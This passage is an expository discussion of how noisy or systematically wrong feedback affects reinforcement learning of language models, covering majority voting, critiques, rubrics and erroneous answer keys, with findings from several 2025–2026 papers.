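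In a scheduling task from *Limits of Generalization in RLVR* (2025), a reward-trained model with 7 billion parameters found the exact right sequence at least once in 256 attempts on about 64% of problems, but its majority answer was right on only about 34%. On roughly 30% of problems, the model could produce the right answer but majority voting did not select it. Voting was still far more useful than before reward training, when the majority answer was right on 0.4% of problems.

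In the study of instability during pretraining, researchers also took the most common answer among up to 20 checkpoints. This made answers to multiple-choice questions steadier without changing any weights, but it required running all the checkpoints on every question.

### Critiques and rubrics

A written critique can show a model which part of its answer to change, whereas a low score cannot. People in cue-learning experiments had a similar difficulty when they saw only outcomes, and information about how the cues worked sometimes helped them more than outcomes alone. By analogy, critiques, or *rubrics* that list separate criteria for an answer, might also help models, but no experiment described here tests whether they make a model's answers more consistent.

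*Expanding the Capabilities of Reinforcement Learning via Text Feedback* (2026) describes training in which a model attempts a problem, receives a critique and tries again, with the aim of eventually improving its first attempts. Critiques helped mainly when the first attempt had failed.

More informative feedback can still produce noisy updates. For example, rewarding the improvement from the first attempt to the second uses a single attempt's score as the baseline. If half of first attempts succeed, this baseline adds about 0.25 to the variance of the answer's weight in the update, while a baseline averaged over eight attempts adds about 0.03. Rewarding improvement also teaches the model nothing when both attempts succeed.

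A rubric with ten criteria gives ten scores, but the noise falls tenfold only if the judge's mistakes on different criteria are independent. A judge that misunderstands the whole answer may get all ten wrong. The model must also be able to act on the feedback. Castellan's students gained nothing from cue weights they could not turn into a rule, and a critique too abstract for a small model might fail for a similar reason.

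### Errors that all the feedback shares

None of the averaging methods removes an error that is the same in all the feedback. Suppose the right answer is 10, the feedback averages 13 with a standard deviation of 3, and the learner uses k = 0.1. Its final answers average 13 across runs, with a standard deviation of 0.69. Averaging the last 50 states reduces the standard deviation to 0.38 but leaves the average at 13, so the squared error falls only from 9.5 to 9.1. Without this averaging, about one run in 70 ends within 1.5 of the right answer by luck, compared with about one in 20,000 with it.

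The same applies to averaged reward models. For example, an average of the five models that Fein and colleagues tested would probably still penalise expressions of doubt.

A large enough batch can average out a scorer's random mistakes, but a wrong answer in the answer key causes the same error every time. *Noisy Data is Destructive to Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) argues that some earlier evidence of robustness came from supposedly wrong data that included correct answers. In its experiments with truly wrong data, neither of two more advanced methods of stabilising training beat ordinary GRPO.

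*Can LLMs Learn to Reason Robustly under Noisy Supervision?* (2026) divides errors in the answer key into wrong answers the model can produce and wrong answers it cannot. If the model never produces the wrong answer, all its attempts score zero and it learns nothing from the question under GRPO. If it sometimes does, training rewards the mistake. The paper proposes correcting the answer key during training.

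*When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?* (2026) tested the more harmful kind of error by replacing right answers with the model's own most common wrong answer. Some models tolerated some of these errors, but a Llama model learned the wrong answers to mathematics problems nearly as fast as the right ones. When the researchers rewarded agreement with the majority of the model's own answers, prolonged training caused the reward to spike and performance then dropped.

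These remedies make answers and runs disagree less, so developers who treat disagreement as a warning sign will get fewer warnings, including about errors that remain. To find an error that the answers or runs share, they need feedback whose mistakes have a different cause, such as expert checks on a random sample of the answers that the usual scorer rated highly.
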